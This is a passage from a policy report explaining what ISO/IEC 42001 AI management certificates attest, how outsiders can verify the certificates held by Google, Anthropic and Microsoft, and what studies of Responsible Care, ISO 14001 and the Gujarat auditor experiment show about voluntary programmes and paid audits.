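5. how many serious problems they reported, and how many of these Microsoft fixed before launch.

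The universities could supply most of this without Microsoft's help, unless their contracts forbid it. Any American public universities among the 18 may also have to release those contracts under state public-records laws, although these often exempt trade secrets. Only Microsoft can give the full number of fixes, but the researchers could check whether the problems they reported still occur in the product.

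## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attest, and how can an outsider check one?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate records an auditing firm's conclusion that an organisation's AI management system meets the standard. This is assurance about how the organisation runs its AI work, and it often covers only part of the organisation. Google listed "Certified Gemini app" among its outcomes in February 2025, which a reader could easily have misread as meaning that auditors had tested the app and found it safe.

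### What the standard requires

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC, which sets electrical standards, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Every certified organisation has to meet the requirements in clauses 4 to 10, which are structured like ISO's older standards for quality and information security.

| Clause | Subject | What an auditor might ask to see |
|---|---|---|
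| 4. Context | What the organisation does with AI, whom it affects, and where the management system begins and ends | The written scope |
| 5. Leadership | Senior managers' commitment, policy and responsibilities | The AI policy and the names of the people in charge |
| 6. Planning | Risks, effects on people, and objectives | The criteria for an acceptable risk |
| 7. Support | Staff, skills and documents | Training records |
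| 8. Operation | Carrying out the plans | Completed risk and impact assessments |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitoring, internal audits and management reviews | Minutes of the last review |
| 10. Improvement | Correcting failures | A log of problems and what staff did about them |

The standard also lists controls in Annex A, covering subjects such as data quality, AI system testing, information for users and dealings with suppliers. Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, counts 38 controls under nine objectives. He works for Schellman, which sells certification.

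An organisation doesn't have to apply all 38 controls in Annex A. It assesses its risks, decides what to do about them, and compares its decisions with the annex to check that it hasn't overlooked anything. It then writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it applies and explains why it left out the rest. A company that buys all its models from others might leave out some controls on development, for example. Google Cloud tells customers on its *ISO/IEC 42001* page that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

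The standard requires both a risk assessment and an impact assessment. In the risk assessment, the organisation identifies what could go wrong and compares each risk with criteria it has set itself. The impact assessment covers an AI system's consequences for individuals, groups and society. A recruitment tool that rejects good applicants may harm them badly while having little effect on its maker, so the impact assessment can uncover harms that a company would miss if it considered only its own risks.

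### How a conforming company can release an unsafe model

Control A.6.2.4 in Annex A requires the organisation to define and document how it tests its AI systems and the criteria it uses. An auditor would ask for the written procedure, pick a few recent releases and ask for their test results. The auditor would then check that staff ran the tests before each release, that the right person approved the results, and that somebody followed up any failures.

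Suppose two companies test their chatbots with requests for dangerous instructions. Company A allows a release if the model gives harmful answers to at most 5% of the requests. Its model does so for 4%, and the paperwork is complete. Company B's limit is 0.1%, and its model gives harmful answers to 0.05%, but the team released it the day before the responsible manager signed the results. The auditor could record a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement) against B and find nothing wrong with A's release, even though A's model gave harmful answers 80 times as often.

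Auditors have some room to question company A's limit. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) is a checklist from India's accreditation board that reproduces many of the international rules for auditors. Those rules require an audit to ensure that the client has identified the controls its own risk assessment calls for, and to determine whether the management system is effective. If company A's risk assessment described a 4% failure rate as intolerable, the auditor could object. But the standard sets no safety threshold of its own. The main part of the audit is meant to confirm that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures".

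The rules also don't require auditors to test a model themselves. Auditors must use interviews, observation and documents, and may add other methods. When Coalfire (2025) began selling ISO/IEC 42001 certification, it offered model testing as an extra part of the package.

### Who checks the auditors

ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone. Certification bodies, which are mostly private firms, audit organisations and issue the certificates. National accreditation bodies, including UKAS in Britain, ANAB in the United States and NABCB in India, check that the certification bodies are competent. According to Sigman, an accreditation body reviews a certification body's procedures and the competence of its audit teams, watches it carry out an audit, and repeats the process every year.

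Accreditation bodies apply two standards to firms that certify AI management systems. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers certification of any management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds rules for AI. Google announced its certifications in December 2024, so its first audits came before the AI rules were final.

Under the AI rules, a certification body can't advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits under any name. Each auditor needs at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of audit training and some experience auditing other management systems.

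An auditor with a year of AI experience can probably judge whether a company followed its testing procedure, but may not be able to judge whether a test of how much an AI model could help with biological weapons is any good. The audit team's members must together cover the client's technical field, and the team can bring in outside experts. But AI auditing is a young profession, and for up to two years after the year of publication, team leaders can count experience with information-security audits in place of experience with AI audits.

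The company being audited chooses and pays the certification body, so an auditor who is too strict may lose the client. To try to limit this pressure, the rules bar anyone who worked on the audit from deciding whether to grant the certificate, and they require the certification body to show that its income doesn't compromise its judgement. The company can still switch to another accredited body. Researchers have studied how this payment arrangement affects audits in older industries.

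### What happens in an audit

A first audit has two stages. In stage 1, which Sigman says typically takes one or two days, the auditors read the documents and decide whether the organisation is ready. In stage 2, which usually takes one to three weeks, they interview staff, examine records and check whether people do what the documents require. For comparison, METR's team spent eleven weeks on a single number in Anthropic's risk report, though that was a harder task than checking whether a company follows its own procedures.

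Auditors class each nonconformity as major or minor. Before granting a certificate, the certification body must verify that the company has corrected every major nonconformity. For minor ones, it only has to accept the company's plan to correct them, so a newly certified company may still have known problems to fix.

A certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors return at least once each calendar year for a surveillance audit, which is shorter and doesn't have to cover the whole system. Before the certificate expires, they carry out a fuller recertification audit. If the company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, the certification body must suspend the certificate, and can later withdraw it or remove the failing parts from its scope.

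Auditors look at only a sample of the evidence at each visit. Suppose a company made 40 releases in a year and skipped a required safety review for four of them. An auditor who picks five releases at random has a 57% chance of picking none of the four:

(36/40) × (35/39) × (34/38) × (33/37) × (32/36) ≈ 0.57

Certification bodies acknowledge this limit. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2026) covers Google's quality management system under a different standard, ISO 9001. Because its auditors work from samples, the firm states in the certificate that it gives no "assurance on the performance" of the company it certifies.

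The auditors' findings mostly stay private. According to NABCB, a certification body must keep what it learns about a client confidential unless the client has made it public or the body has told the client in advance that it will publish it. If auditors find an immediate and significant risk, such as a safety risk, they must report it to the client and, if possible, to the certification body, but this rule doesn't require them to tell the public or a regulator. A company could therefore hold a certificate while its audit report describes a serious problem, at least until the certification body decides what to do.

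### How to check a certificate

An outsider can check a company's claim in six steps:

1. **Get the certificate.** Many companies keep it on a "trust centre", a website for compliance documents. A press release or a logo isn't a substitute.
2. **Read the scope statement.** It should identify the activities, products and services the certificate covers, and at which sites. To find out whether auditors looked at how the company builds its models, look for words such as "training" or "development".
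3. **Identify the certification body and its accreditation.** Accreditation applies to particular standards, so a firm accredited to certify information security may not be accredited for ISO/IEC 42001.
4. **Look the certificate up somewhere the company doesn't control.** This could be the certification body's own directory or IAF CertSearch, an international database of accredited certificates. If it isn't in either, ask the certification body.
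5. **Check the dates.** Look at the expiry date, and ask whether the certificate is still valid, since the firm could have suspended it since printing it.
6. **Ask the company for its Statement of Applicability.** The certificate should give the version number, so a reader can make sure the company sends the version the auditors used.

NABCB lists what a certification body must tell outsiders on request: whether a certificate is valid, who holds it, and which standard, location and scope it covers. The certification body can withhold some of this in exceptional cases, such as when a client has security concerns. It has no similar duty to release the Statement of Applicability or the audit report, so an outsider depends on the company for those.

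For example, A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) was issued to Automation Anywhere, which sells software for automating office work. The scope covers "All AI based automation software products, service platforms and solutions" that the company delivers to customers. This includes its own models and language models from other suppliers, such as those it gets through Microsoft and Google. The certificate lists the departments involved, from data science to legal. It expires on 21 October 2028 and refers to version 1.2 of the Statement of Applicability, dated 4 June 2025.

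The certificate's broad scope covers what Automation Anywhere's staff do when they design, test and support products that use those models, but not how Microsoft's or Google's suppliers trained the models. A-LIGN also states that the certificate "shall in no way imply" that the company's products, processes or services are certified.

The certificate misprints the auditing standard as "170201-1" instead of 17021-1. An error like this might make a reader suspect a forgery, but a careful forger could produce a document with no errors, so the lookup in step 4 is much better evidence than the document's appearance. A-LIGN also invites readers to contact it to validate the certificate.

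### What Google, Anthropic and Microsoft have certified

The three companies differ in how much of this they provide in their public statements:

| | Google | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First announced | December 2024 | January 2025 | March 2025 for Microsoft 365 Copilot; July 2025 for some Azure services |
| What the company says it covers | Google Cloud Platform, Workspace and the Gemini app | Its "AI management system" | Named Copilot and Azure AI services |
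| Certification body named | No | Schellman | Mastermind, for the July 2025 certificate |
| Accreditation body named | No | ANAB | IAS, for the July 2025 certificate |
| Where to find the certificate | IAF CertSearch | Trust Center | Service Trust Portal |
| Whether it covers model training | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

On 6 December 2024, Google's *HIPAA and additional ISO certifications for the Gemini app* (2024) announced the certification of the app "on web and mobile". Google Cloud followed twelve days later. In *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, Manfra (2024) correctly said that the certification was for Google's AI management system and called it accredited, but she did not name the certification body or state the scope. She also wrote that it gave customers further assurance that Google's AI services met industry standards for "quality,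 safety, and ethical considerations", which goes too far because the standard sets requirements for the management system, not for the safety of the services.

Google Cloud now refers to one certificate for Google Cloud, Workspace and Gemini, and directs readers to IAF CertSearch to find it. The product names don't show whether its scope includes training the models. Google DeepMind trains the Gemini models, while other teams build the app and sell the cloud service. A certificate could cover everything from collecting the training data to answering the customer, or only turning a finished model into a product.

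A certificate that names a product may not cover all the work behind it. For example, EY CertifyPoint limits the scope of Google's ISO 9001 certificate for Google Cloud and Workspace to "software development, deployment, and customer support processes for Enterprise Customers", and gives the details for each product in separate extracts. The AI certificate may have quite different wording, so a reader shouldn't assume the same limits apply.

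Google's 2026 report doesn't mention the certification. Expiry is an unlikely reason, because a certificate granted around December 2024 would normally last until about December 2027, though the certification body would have to confirm that it is still valid.

Anthropic (2025) named Schellman as the certification body and ANAB as the accreditation body for its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and said the certificate was available in its Trust Center. A reader can also search Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* by company, certificate number or standard.

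The announcement doesn't quote the certificate's scope. It refers to policies for designing, developing and deploying AI systems, which suggests at least some development work is included. Anthropic lists the certification in a help article about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its service for developers. For consumer products, such as the free and Pro versions of Claude, it sends readers to a separate article. The scope might exclude consumer products, or this might only be how Anthropic organised its help pages.

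A second registry entry, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), confirms that the industry association has listed the company under ISO/IEC 42001, but it has no scope statement. The entry is dated 21 October 2025, nine months after Anthropic's announcement, so readers shouldn't take that as the date of the first certificate.

**Microsoft** divides its certifications by product. Its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists the services in scope as "Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat", its AI assistants for office work. The overview directs customers to the Service Trust Portal for the certificate and the audit report. An audit report should describe what the auditors examined and any nonconformities they found, so it is potentially the most useful document any of the three companies offers.

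In July 2025 Microsoft announced another certificate, for Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, "including Azure OpenAI models". OpenAI, a separate company, trains those models. Microsoft's management system can cover how it selects, hosts, filters and monitors them, but an audit of Microsoft is unlikely to have examined how OpenAI trained them. To learn about the training, a customer would need a certificate held by OpenAI with training in its scope.

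Microsoft described Mastermind, the certification body, as "ISO-accredited". ISO doesn't accredit anyone, but Microsoft's sentence also names IAS, a US accreditation body, so a reader can still check the accreditation.

SecurityBrief Asia reports that Microsoft's 2026 responsible-AI report adds GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, to the list and refers to "Foundry" rather than "Foundry Models". The scope statement would show whether the certificate now covers more of Foundry or the name was only shortened.

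Microsoft has also used the word "recertification" loosely. In May 2026 Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* quoted the company as calling recertification "the annual proof point of continuous improvement". But recertification normally happens every three years, and the first Copilot certificate was only a year old. Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* describes the event as a surveillance audit in March 2026, which fits the cycle much better. The auditors found no nonconformities, meaning no breaches of the requirements in the sample they checked, and suggested no improvements. That is a good result, but it comes from one of the shorter yearly audits.

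The accounting firm EY's role before the first certificate is also unclear. EY writes that its teams tested Copilot's AI features against the standard, "ultimately resulting in" certification. This could mean that EY was the certification body, or that it was an adviser preparing Microsoft for someone else's audit. The difference matters because the same body can't do both. The issuer's name on the March 2025 certificate should make EY's role clearer.

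### Why Google's "mature" rating is not a certification

Google's 2025 summary page lists the ISO/IEC 42001 certification close to Coalfire's "mature" rating and mentions the standard in both. But the rating came from a mock audit of Vertex AI. Pote and colleagues call this kind of audit a readiness assessment, and it helps a company fix gaps before the real audit.

Coalfire did the assessment in late 2023, and the final standard came out only that December. The firm didn't announce its accreditation to certify against ISO/IEC 42001 until June 2025, so the 2023 assessment can't have produced an accredited certificate from Coalfire. The word "mature" doesn't come from the standard either. A company either gets a certificate or doesn't, with no grades in the standard for how well it did.

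A readiness assessment can be more useful to the company than a certificate, because the assessors can tell it what to fix, while certification auditors aren't allowed to recommend specific solutions. For the same reason, one firm shouldn't do both jobs for the same client. Under the current AI certification rules, a certification body can look at a client's readiness only to determine the scope of the audit and whether the client is ready for it. A full mock audit with advice would probably break the rules if the same firm then issued the certificate. Nothing suggests that Coalfire issued Google's certificate, but this potential conflict is another reason for Google to name the body that did.

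### False and misleading certificates

A company can mislead people about its certification without forging anything. Sigman describes an organisation that claimed to be the first in the world certified against ISO/IEC 42001 before ISO had published the final standard. He doesn't name the organisation, and he has a commercial interest in the subject because his employer sells accredited certificates. But the publication date supports his objection, since an auditor could at most have assessed the organisation against a draft.

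The six steps catch some problems more reliably than others. A forged certificate shouldn't appear in the certification body's directory. A firm without accreditation may issue a real certificate, but a search of the accreditation body's records should show that nobody has checked the firm's competence. The scope statement shows when a company has used a certificate for one product to advertise another.

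A careless audit by an accredited firm is much harder to detect, because the certificate would be genuine, the dates would be correct, and the directory would confirm them. Signs of trouble might be an audit far too short for the company's size, or a certification body that also sold the company advice, but an outsider would usually need the audit report to see these. The main protection is the accreditation body, which watches some audits in person but can't watch them all.

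Certified companies have to sign an agreement not to make misleading statements about their certification. According to NABCB, they can't imply that a certificate covers activities outside its scope, or that the certification body has certified a product. Google's phrase "Certified Gemini app" comes close to implying product certification, although a sympathetic reader might see it as shorthand for the management system behind the app. The certification body has to deal with misleading claims, and can ask for a correction, suspend or withdraw the certificate, publicise the breach or go to court.

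Anyone can complain to the certification body about a company it has certified. The body must have a process for investigating complaints, and people who weren't involved in the matter must make or approve the decision. Whenever possible, the body should tell the complainant the outcome. But it decides together with the company and the complainant whether to make the matter public, so a lack of published complaints isn't evidence that nobody has complained.

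### Where the standard stands under the EU AI Act

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show that a company complies with the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Sigman makes this point too, but thinks the standard is useful preparation for the Act because both cover many of the same subjects, including risk management, testing and documentation.

European standards bodies write harmonised standards for the Act at the European Commission's request. If the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it benefit from a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities start by assuming that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001 came out before the Act became law and was not written to serve as a harmonised standard. The European bodies have been drafting a separate standard,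 prEN 18286, for the quality management systems that the Act requires from providers of high-risk AI systems.

A separate standard is needed mainly because the law limits what a company can decide for itself. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set its own objectives and criteria for acceptable risk, but the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to meet legal requirements meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whatever its business objectives. A company could run an orderly management system with a lenient risk limit and keep its certificate while breaking the law. The auditing rules include a note that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

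A reader can check whether a standard gives the presumption by looking for its number in the Official Journal. A company that says only that its certificate "supports" compliance with the Act may be right, but that is a much weaker claim.

### What certification is good for

The best argument for certification is that it makes a company keep evidence it might not otherwise have. A company without a management system can say after an accident that it had tested the model, and nobody may be able to tell whether it did. A certified company should have a dated test result, the name of the person who approved it, and a record of any problem that staff decided to accept. It could still lie, but only by forging records or persuading employees to mislead an auditor, which is much riskier than writing a vague sentence in a report.

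Auditors also see evidence that coalition partners and most outside testers don't, such as the minutes of the meeting that approved a release. If a company withholds material such as source code or raw data from its auditors, the certification body must decide whether it can still do an adequate audit. If it can't, it must tell the company that the audit won't take place until they agree on access.

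Certification probably benefits companies with few existing procedures the most. Sigman notes that Microsoft requires some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI to get certified, which may lead a small supplier to write its first proper risk assessment. Google had much less to change. Pote and colleagues found that it already scored risks and assessed them on a regular schedule, and that it set its AI objectives by the same method as its information-security objectives. For a company like that, a certificate may mostly confirm what it was already doing.

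Repeat visits also make auditors less likely to miss a problem when they check only a sample. In the invented company that skipped four of its 40 safety reviews, the auditors had a 57% chance of missing the problem on one visit. If the company kept skipping the same share and the auditors took a fresh sample of five each year, the chance of missing it on all three visits would be about 19%. A certified company must promptly tell the certification body about major changes, such as a new owner, the departure of key technical staff or a wider range of certified work, and the auditors can return at short notice to investigate a complaint.

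## Did voluntary programmes and paid audits change conduct in other industries?

Voluntary programmes and paid audits have changed conduct in some industries and made no visible difference in others. The evidence comes from chemicals, manufacturing and clothing, because AI certification is too young for the same kind of study. Researchers could examine only about two years of conduct under Google's and Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, while the best-known study of a voluntary programme in the chemical industry used ten years.

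### A chemical industry programme without penalties

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Few people outside the industry distinguished one chemical company from another, so an accident at one could damage them all. King and Lenox write in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices.

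The codes required companies to adopt certain practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but let each company decide how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress once a year and did not need an outsider to check the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but at the time of the study it never had.

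King and Lenox could test the programme because US law already required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. They collected reports from 3,606 facilities for 1987 to 1996 and added up each facility's releases, weighting each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of the same size in the same line of business would normally emit, and scored each facility on the difference between its actual and expected emissions. Without that step, a large fibre plant would look worse than a small producer of industrial gases however well its managers ran it.

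Members of Responsible Care improved no faster than other companies. In the first analysis they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time. The second method can estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period, and membership grew only from 130 to 160 firms, so it could easily miss a modest effect in either direction.

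Over the same ten years, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. A member that cut its own by 40% would have had an impressive figure for its annual report, but would have done worse than the industry overall. Without a comparison group, a company's progress since joining a programme is therefore weak evidence that the programme worked.

King and Lenox also found that non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at about the same pace as before. They suggest that the programme may have drawn campaigners' and customers' attention to the companies outside it. Lenox later attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

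The study has weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. Responsible Care also covered worker safety and emergency planning, and members may have done better there. King and Lenox chose not to measure accidents because they are too rare to show much about one company's performance.

The industry replied in 2002 that the programme had changed, replacing the old codes with a management system and adding a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King wrote that, according to a federal government report, the research played a direct role in improving Responsible Care. If so, a published measurement by outsiders helped improve the programme in a way that the association's own yearly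 self-assessments had not.

### Why it matters who joins

Companies choose whether to join a programme or seek a certificate, so members and non-members differ before the programme has any effect. Researchers call this selection. Suppose a region has fifty well-run factories that emit 10 tonnes a year each and fifty badly run ones that emit 30. A certificate that changes nothing attracts 40 of the well-run factories and 10 of the badly run ones. The certified factories then emit 14 tonnes on average and the rest emit 26, so the certifier could truthfully advertise that certified factories pollute 46% less.

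Voluntary programmes can also attract worse performers. King and Lenox found that dirtier companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, as were larger and better-known ones. A company with a poor record has more to learn from other members and more use for a respectable label if something goes wrong.

A programme full of poor performers can look good when researchers compare improvement, even if it looks bad when they compare emissions. Part of the reason is chance, since a factory that has a large spill one year will usually do better the next, whether or not it has joined a programme. Researchers can reduce these problems by comparing companies with similar histories or by following the same company over time. The most reliable method is to choose by lottery which companies take part, but this is rarely possible with certificates.

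### What happened after companies got certificates

The closest older counterpart to ISO/IEC 42001 is ISO 14001, a 1996 standard for environmental management systems. Companies can hire outside auditors to certify them against either standard. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act classes as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers controlled for each facility's earlier emissions, its legal record and its decision to seek certification.

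In a companion paper, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 facilities and found that certified ones spent less time in breach of government regulations than they would have without the certificate. They had no direct evidence of the reason, but guessed that outside audits discourage deliberate violations and that a management system helps managers who break rules because they don't know them.

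These results are much better than those for Responsible Care, although ISO 14001 admits any company willing to pay for a proper system, even one with a poor legal record. One obvious possible explanation is outside audits, which Responsible Care lacked at the time. Cost may also matter, since setting up and auditing a system cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility, which would put off a company that wanted only a logo. But the studies covered different industries and used different methods, and even careful controls can miss something. For example, an ambitious new environmental manager might be the reason a plant both sought a certificate and cut its emissions.

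Later research has not settled the matter. Erauskin‐Tolosa, Zubeltzu‐Jaka and colleagues (2020) called the existing findings "scattered and inconclusive" in *ISO 14001, EMAS and environmental performance*, a meta-analysis that pools the results of earlier studies. Much of that research relies on questionnaires filled in by companies' own managers, so it has the same weakness as self-reports.

Studies may disagree partly because the effect of certification really does vary. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, examined toxic releases by American makers of transport equipment and concluded that encouraging certification might be an effective policy for large firms. Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, found that the standard's effect on pollution depends on how strict a country's own regulations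 are. Certification that reduced pollution in one country may therefore do little in another.

Google also holds a certificate for ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and those that survived grew faster in sales, employment and average pay than the surviving non-adopters. The adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not fall.

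Matching can't rule out that better-run companies both sought the certificate and prospered. But even if the standard caused all of these gains, the companies benefited greatly while their workers' safety improved little or not at all. This isn't a failure of ISO 9001, which is a quality standard. But evidence that certified companies do well doesn't show that other people are safer, so it matters which outcome a certificate improved.

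### Standards that stay on paper

Average results are weak partly because of decoupling, where a company adopts a policy or standard on paper without changing its daily practice. A company can write a procedure for testing emissions, train one person to explain it to auditors, and let the night shift ignore it.

Researchers measured how thoroughly facilities with ISO 14001 certificates carried out the standard, and found decoupling among them. As a group, certified facilities had no better environmental performance than uncertified ones. Only those that carried out the standard thoroughly performed better. The group average hides this difference, and the certificate doesn't show which facilities those are.

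Companies seem to decide how far to comply partly by considering who will notice. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that ISO-certified firms in China chose their level of compliance strategically, based on what customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them, what penalties the firms expected and what they were able to do. A supplier therefore has less reason to do more than obtain the certificate if its customers file it and never visit.

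In 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan against SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. Within weeks a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows, both clear breaches of the standard. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) cites the case as an example of how little a buyer may learn from an audit. The certificate was genuine, but the factory may have unlocked its doors for the auditors, or the auditors may have overlooked the locked exits.

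### Paying auditors to tell the truth

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives the strongest evidence on how auditors' incentives affect what they report. Since 1996 the state had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as companies do for ISO/IEC 42001. Auditors visited three times a year, measured pollution in the air and water, and sent their readings to the factory and the state regulator.

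The rules already required audit teams to renew their licences every two years, barred audit firms from working for the same factory more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to disqualify auditors for false reports. Yet regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

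Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The other half carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
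3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided the difference by the normal spread of back-check readings. They averaged these scores separately for water and air, then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant a perfect match, and a negative score meant that the auditor had reported less pollution than the back-check found.

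Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories under the old system. The law allowed 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of air from a boiler chimney. Auditors under the old system put only 7% of factories above that limit, but the back-checks put 59% above it. The auditors' favourite result was a narrow pass:

| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Old system | New system |
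|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Real pollution levels don't cluster just below a legal limit like this, and the back-checks confirmed that these hadn't. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the factories where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest people.

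About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution at factories in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong, gives the reduction as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This pattern fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. Those penalties included cutting off water or electricity, which the regulator had done to about one factory in ten in the year before the study.

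The estimate of 0.21 depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine. The fall was clear only for water pollution.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all four. Reported pollution jumped just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers didn't randomly assign it separately. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still attract business, even with back-checks. If auditors were paid more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the money and invent the readings.

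Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software that gives neither the factory nor the regulator a say in who does the audit.

### What makes factory auditors report fewer problems

Short and colleagues looked for similar pressures in a much larger set of audits, but they didn't run an experiment. One of the world's largest auditing companies gave them the results of 16,795 inspections at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked suppliers to well-known brands for child labour, unpaid wages, blocked fire exits and other breaches of the brands' codes. The researchers compared audits of the same factory with each other, so permanent differences between factories couldn't explain the results.

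Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They reported 8% fewer when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid, and 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. All-male teams reported fewer violations than all-female or mixed teams. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses in audit skills would report about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. The researchers found no clear effect from postgraduate degrees.

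The study's main weakness is that Short and colleagues counted reported violations and had no back-checks to show the true number. A returning auditor might report fewer violations because they had become friends with the manager, or because the factory had fixed what they found last time. The researchers controlled for the number of earlier audits, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

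The 8% difference is much smaller than the change in Gujarat. The two figures measure different things, but the way auditors were paid may also help explain the gap. An auditor paid by a brand still has a client to please, and a brand that urgently needs its order may not welcome bad news either. In Gujarat, the auditor's income no longer depended on pleasing anyone who wanted a pass.

*Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) concludes that audited organisations shouldn't pay their auditors, that auditors should rotate, and that training matters. Gujarat's old system already limited an audit firm to three years at one factory and still produced false reports, which suggests that rotation is not enough by itself.

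### When voluntary schemes have worked

The clearest success that King and Lenox contrast with Responsible Care is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect each other's plants. Joseph Rees, whose research they cite, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Only a small number of companies took part, and regulation limited the competition between them. The companies also faced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Twice the institute passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

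The stronger cases tend to have penalties, outside checks and a measurable result. According to King, effective programmes have pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, clear and impartial evaluation, and a way to revise the rules as circumstances change. In Gujarat, the regulator could punish a factory, a second team could repeat the measurement, and the law set a number to compare it with. Better audits would probably have achieved much less there if the regulator had ignored them.

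A scheme can have all three without being run by a government. King and Lenox suggest that certifiers, campaigners or the press could take on some of these tasks, provided they are independent and well informed. But they point out that they could study the chemical industry only because the law forced its factories to publish their emissions, and that an investigation like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

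AI safety is one of those industries for now, mainly because it has no agreed measure like tonnes emitted. A back-check in Gujarat repeated the audit's method at the same chimney and produced a number in the same units. AI developers choose their own tests and limits, and many of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined would be a poor substitute for a pollution reading because they mostly track general capability.

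The worst outcomes are also rare, so years without a catastrophe would be as weak evidence about an AI company's safety as years without an explosion are about a chemical plant's. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models. King and Lenox compared about 1,500 firms, whereas the Frontier Model Forum has six members, too few to separate the effect of joining from other differences between them. The many smaller companies that hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates would be easier to study, but they mostly use models trained by others.

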